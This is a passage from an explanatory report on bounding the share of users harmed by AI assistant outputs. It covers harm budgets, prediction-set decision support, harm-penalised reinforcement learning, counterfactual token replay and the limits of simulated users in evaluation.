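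How large λ should be is a moral question that a larger trial would not answer. Setting it to zero, as Dawid and Senn do, maximises recoveries but is also a moral choice. A larger trial would also not answer the moral questions of whether a refusal is the neutral starting point and whether bad luck should count as harm when an output improved someone's chances.

People with different values can still agree on a decision if the fraction harmed is low enough. In Watson and Beckers' example, everyone who accepts stochastic monotonicity and has a λ below 2.44 would give the drug. For an output that raises the share of users who are fine from 50% to 60%, the trial results alone are enough for agreement only among people whose λ is below 0.25, meaning they count one user harmed as less than 1.25 users helped.

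## How can developers limit individual harm they cannot measure?

A developer can't find out exactly how many users an output harms, but can often keep the number below a chosen limit. A trial shows the largest number of users the output could be harming, and the developer can restrict who receives it until that number is within the limit. However, this also withholds outputs that would have harmed hardly anyone.

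### Harm budgets

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, apply this idea by setting a limit on expected harm. A decision-maker starts from the treatments people receive now and looks for the changes that most raise the average outcome. The total expected harm from those changes must stay within the limit, even in the worst case consistent with the trial data.

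Suppose every user currently gets a refusal and the budget allows harm to 5% of users. In the trial where 50% of users are fine after a refusal and 60% after the output, the output could harm up to 40% of the people who receive it, so the developer can give it to only one user in eight, picked at random. The share of users who are fine then rises by just 1.25 percentage points.

Developers can help many more users within the same budget if they use recorded traits to decide who gets an output. In the earlier example with equal numbers of long-term and new patients, the output raised the share of long-term patients who were fine from 20% to 90%. It can harm at most 10% of them, or 5% of all users, so the developer can give it to every long-term patient and stay within the budget. The share of all users who are fine then rises from 50% to 85%.

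If the budget doesn't cover everyone who would gain on average, the developer has to decide which groups to move first. Scauda and colleagues rank them by a priority score:

priority score = average gain / worst-case harm

The reasoning is the same as for packing a bag with a weight limit, where it helps to start with the items with the most value per kilogram. In one example, two groups of patients receive various treatments, and the best treatment differs between the groups.

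| Patients | Good outcomes now | Good outcomes with the best treatment | Average gain | Worst-case harm | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| Group 1, treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 45 points | 20% | 2.3 |
| Group 2, treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8.0 |
| Group 2, treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 30 points | 5% | 6.0 |

The patients in the first row have the most to gain on average but come third by priority score. If there are 100 patients in each row and the budget allows harm to 10 people, moving everyone in the last two rows adds 70 good outcomes. Starting with the first row would use up the budget after moving two-thirds of that row's patients and add only 33 good outcomes.

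The order also changes if we assume that a good outcome under one treatment never makes a good outcome under another less likely. The worst-case harm is then smaller, and the patients in the first row come second.

The priority score is also the highest harm aversion at which a change is worthwhile in the worst case. For the output that raises the share of users who are fine from 50% to 60%, the score is 10/40, or 0.25, which is the limit found earlier for agreement based on the trial alone.

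Scauda and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the best plan moves people straight to the best treatment for their group. A developer following this plan would switch a group from refusals directly to the most helpful output. The plan is not always best for graded outcomes, because a mediocre but certain result may cause less harm in the worst case.

In data from 987 patients in I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial with ten treatment arms, ranking by priority score gave a substantially different order from ranking by average gain. But the groups were small, and simulations with the trial's group sizes identified only about half of the groups that belonged in the top three or top six. The researchers present the analysis as an illustration, not clinical advice.

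Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that a harm budget for the whole population doesn't protect every group within it. All the permitted harm could fall on one small group. A developer could set separate limits for vulnerable groups, but then a single ranking would generally no longer give the best plan. The budget also favours the status quo, because it doesn't count people who do badly under the current refusals.

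### Advice that makes an expert wrong

Limiting harm is easier when a task has a correct answer that someone eventually learns. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives an expert a shortlist of answers, such as possible diagnoses, and requires the expert to pick one. The shortlist can raise average accuracy by removing many wrong answers. But if it leaves out the right answer, an expert who would have been right alone will be wrong. The expert is the user here, and the loss would fall on someone else, such as a patient.

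Straitouri and colleagues use two versions of an assumption to calculate how often this happens. In the strong version, an expert who would pick the right answer from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption, the shortlist does harm only when the expert would have been right alone and the right answer is missing from the list. Researchers can count these cases from experts' unaided answers, before anybody uses the software. However, they can't test the assumption, because they would need to see how the same expert chooses from both lists in the same case.

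The weaker version assumes only that experts' average success rate is at least as high with a shorter list, provided it contains the right answer. An experiment can test this, but the assumption gives only a range for the harm. Suppose experts working alone get 77 of 100 cases right. The shortlist omits the right answer in three of those 77 cases and includes it in 18 of the 23 they get wrong. Under the strong assumption, the shortlist does harm in three cases. Under the weaker one, it could do harm in anywhere from three to 21, because experts could still make up to 18 mistakes when the list includes the right answer, and these might all be in cases they would have got right alone.

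To keep harm below a cap, Straitouri and colleagues test lists of different lengths on past cases and count the harmful cases for each length, adding one imaginary case. With 500 past cases and a 1% cap, a list length is acceptable only if it led to harm in at most four of them, since (4 + 1)/501 is just under 1%. If the strong assumption holds and new cases resemble the old ones, this method keeps the expected harm within the cap.

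The method was tested on judgements of distorted photographs, including 194,407 judgements by 2,751 people who used shortlists. Under the strong assumption, every system that shortened the list caused some harm. The systems with the highest average accuracy exceeded a 1% cap on harm, so a developer would have to give up some accuracy to meet it.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) instead have the expert first propose a set of answers, which the AI then revises. They set separate limits on how often the AI drops a right answer that the expert proposed and how often it fails to add one that the expert missed. Because the expert answers first, researchers can compare the unaided answer with the AI's revision in the same case. The unaided answer only approximates what would have happened without the AI, because a doctor working alone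 might have thought for longer and changed her mind.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extended this to conversations in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. They randomly assigned 50 people to one of three AI assistants and asked them to estimate how many shapes were in a picture they saw for one second. Each person gave a range of three numbers, saw the assistant's suggestions, and revised the range. With one assistant, people whose first range included the right number dropped it in 35.3% of trials where the AI left that number out, and in 5.1% of trials where it did not. Part of that gap may come from harder pictures, which could mislead both the person and the AI.

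The comparison between randomly assigned assistants is better evidence. People abandoned right answers more often when the assistant's target rate for this was 30% than when it was 5%. The software kept to these targets by adjusting itself after each trial, once it had the correct count, but a general assistant rarely receives the correct answer.

### Harm penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of decisions by rewarding good results. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to include harm in the reward. The reward for each decision is its outcome minus β times the harm rate, the estimated share of people in the same situation who would have done better under a reference action. A larger β produces a more cautious system. The researchers prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to maximising outcomes under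 a limit on total harm, if β matches the limit.

This method estimates the harm rate by assuming a correlation between each person's outcomes under the two actions. Unlike a harm budget, it doesn't guard against the worst case. Suppose wellbeing scores average 57 after a refusal and 61 after an output, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. The estimated harm rate is 44% if the correlation is 0, 33% if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 1. No trial can show which correlation is right, so the researchers recommend trying a range of values.

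The method was tested on 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with four possible drug combinations. The last row of the table covers three values of β and three assumed correlations.

| Way of choosing treatments | Estimated outcome score | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 3.3 | 38% |
| Trained for outcomes alone | 6.1 | 27% |
| Trained with a harm penalty | 4.9 to 5.7 | 6.5% to 13% |

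The penalty more than halved the estimated harm rate and lowered the outcome score by 6% to 19%. The researchers assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, but a negative correlation would imply more harm from treatments that are better on average. They report the same 27% for all three correlations, although their formula would normally give a different figure for each. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain. Training an assistant this way would require records of how its users fared.

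### What the assistant would have returned

Running an assistant again can show what else it might have returned to an injured user, but not what she would then have done.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler uses those probabilities to pick one at random. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that saves the random numbers behind an answer and reuses them after someone changes part of the text. In the paper's example, a model says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random numbers, it thanks the user for asking. With the original random numbers, it adds that purple is the colour of lavender.

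The result depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Chatzi and colleagues use Gumbel-Max, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If this sampler picked token A over token B when their probabilities were 60% and 40%, it will pick A again with the same random numbers when they are 70% and 30%. Another sampler with the same probabilities could switch to B, so the probabilities alone don't determine the result, just as trial results don't determine the fraction harmed.

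Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, disputes the need to reuse random numbers. He argues that a language model is meant to choose tokens at random, so running a different prompt is enough to show what the model might have returned to it. Running that prompt many times shows how likely each answer was. In his view, Gumbel-Max adds a preference for answers close to the original, which is useful for some purposes but makes it harder to find small changes to a prompt that would have changed the answer completely.

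Beckers's simpler method seems sufficient for judging the risk to users. If a safer model gives dangerous advice in two of 1,000 runs, it would probably have given a user a better response. Shared random numbers are more useful for comparing models efficiently. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that using them can lead to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

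*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies this kind of replay to AI agents that control other systems. Researchers can reuse the agent's recorded random numbers, but they have to infer the chance events in its surroundings, which for an assistant include the user, and simulate how those surroundings would respond.

### What simulated users can and cannot supply

Researchers can also have a language model play the user, once with the output and once with a refusal, and count how often the output leaves the simulated user worse off. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) explains why this count can't show how many real people are harmed. Researchers can use real data to confirm the simulator's average outcome under each option, but not whether it pairs the two outcomes correctly for each person.

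A simulator might correctly show 50% of users doing fine after a refusal and 60% after the output. If it gives each user the same luck under both options, the output can appear to harm nobody. If it draws their luck separately for each option, the output harms 20%. If good luck after a refusal always means bad luck after the output, it harms 40%. All three simulators match the real averages equally well, so the harm figure comes from the programmer's choice of how to assign luck.

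Even the averages may be wrong. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that a simulated user can turn into a different person during the experiment. In their example, two health coaches talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. If one coach uses technical language, the model may start playing a serious athlete with that coach and someone less active with the other. A difference in the simulated users' satisfaction could then come from the change of person rather than the coaching.

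Lin and colleagues check for this by asking simulated users about traits that the experiment shouldn't affect, such as race. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the simulated populations differ too. Adding traits relevant to the experiment to each user's description substantially reduced the bias in some tests, but adding less relevant traits had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased the bias.

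Long profiles don't guarantee accurate simulations either. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes simulations of real people that used profiles of about 127,000 characters each but still gave substantially biased estimates of how default options affected choices about organ donation and green energy.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an AI agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer relying on them could miss problems that affect those groups.

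Simulated users are still useful for choosing what to test on real people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated and human ratings of assistants in maths tutoring and document writing. The best simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Simulations can also expose dangerous answers without putting anyone at risk. Goyal and colleagues recommend labelling any probability of necessity calculated from simulated users as true "in simulation", which would stop readers from mistaking it for a finding about real users.

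### What a developer could do now

A developer could start by randomly choosing between outputs it would be willing to send anyway, such as two answers about stopping a medicine, both of which doctors consider acceptable. It could record a few relevant traits with users' permission, ask which answer they would prefer, and ask how they are a month later. The traits and preferences could narrow the possible range for the fraction of users harmed.

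Missing replies would widen the range again. Suppose 50% of those who reply are fine after a refusal and 60% after the output, but a fifth of each group never replies. If nothing is assumed about how the missing users fared, the upper bound on the fraction harmed rises from 40% to 52%. The developer would therefore need to work to follow up with users, and those who agree to take part may still differ from those who don't.

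The report could then give the bounds beside the average. In the example with long-term and new patients, it might state that the output raised the share of users who were fine from 50% to 60%, but left between 25% and 40% of all users worse off, including at least half of the new patients. No developer appears to publish figures like these for an assistant.

| Step | Current status |
|---|---|
| Randomise versions of an assistant and compare averages | Documented company practice |
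| Follow up users' wellbeing after randomised conversations | Documented in research trials |
| Limit how often AI suggestions drop an expert's right answer | Tested in experiments, mostly on simple visual tasks |
| Penalise estimated harm during training | Tested on simulated data and synthetic patient records |
| Randomise specific outputs and record users' preferences first | Proposal for assistants |
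| Set a worst-case harm budget for an assistant | Proposal |
| Publish bounds on the fraction harmed beside the average | Proposal |

Companies may be reluctant to publish a range such as 0% to 40%, because readers could mistake the upper figure for an estimate. Giving both ends, along with the traits and assumptions used to calculate them, would make that mistake less likely.
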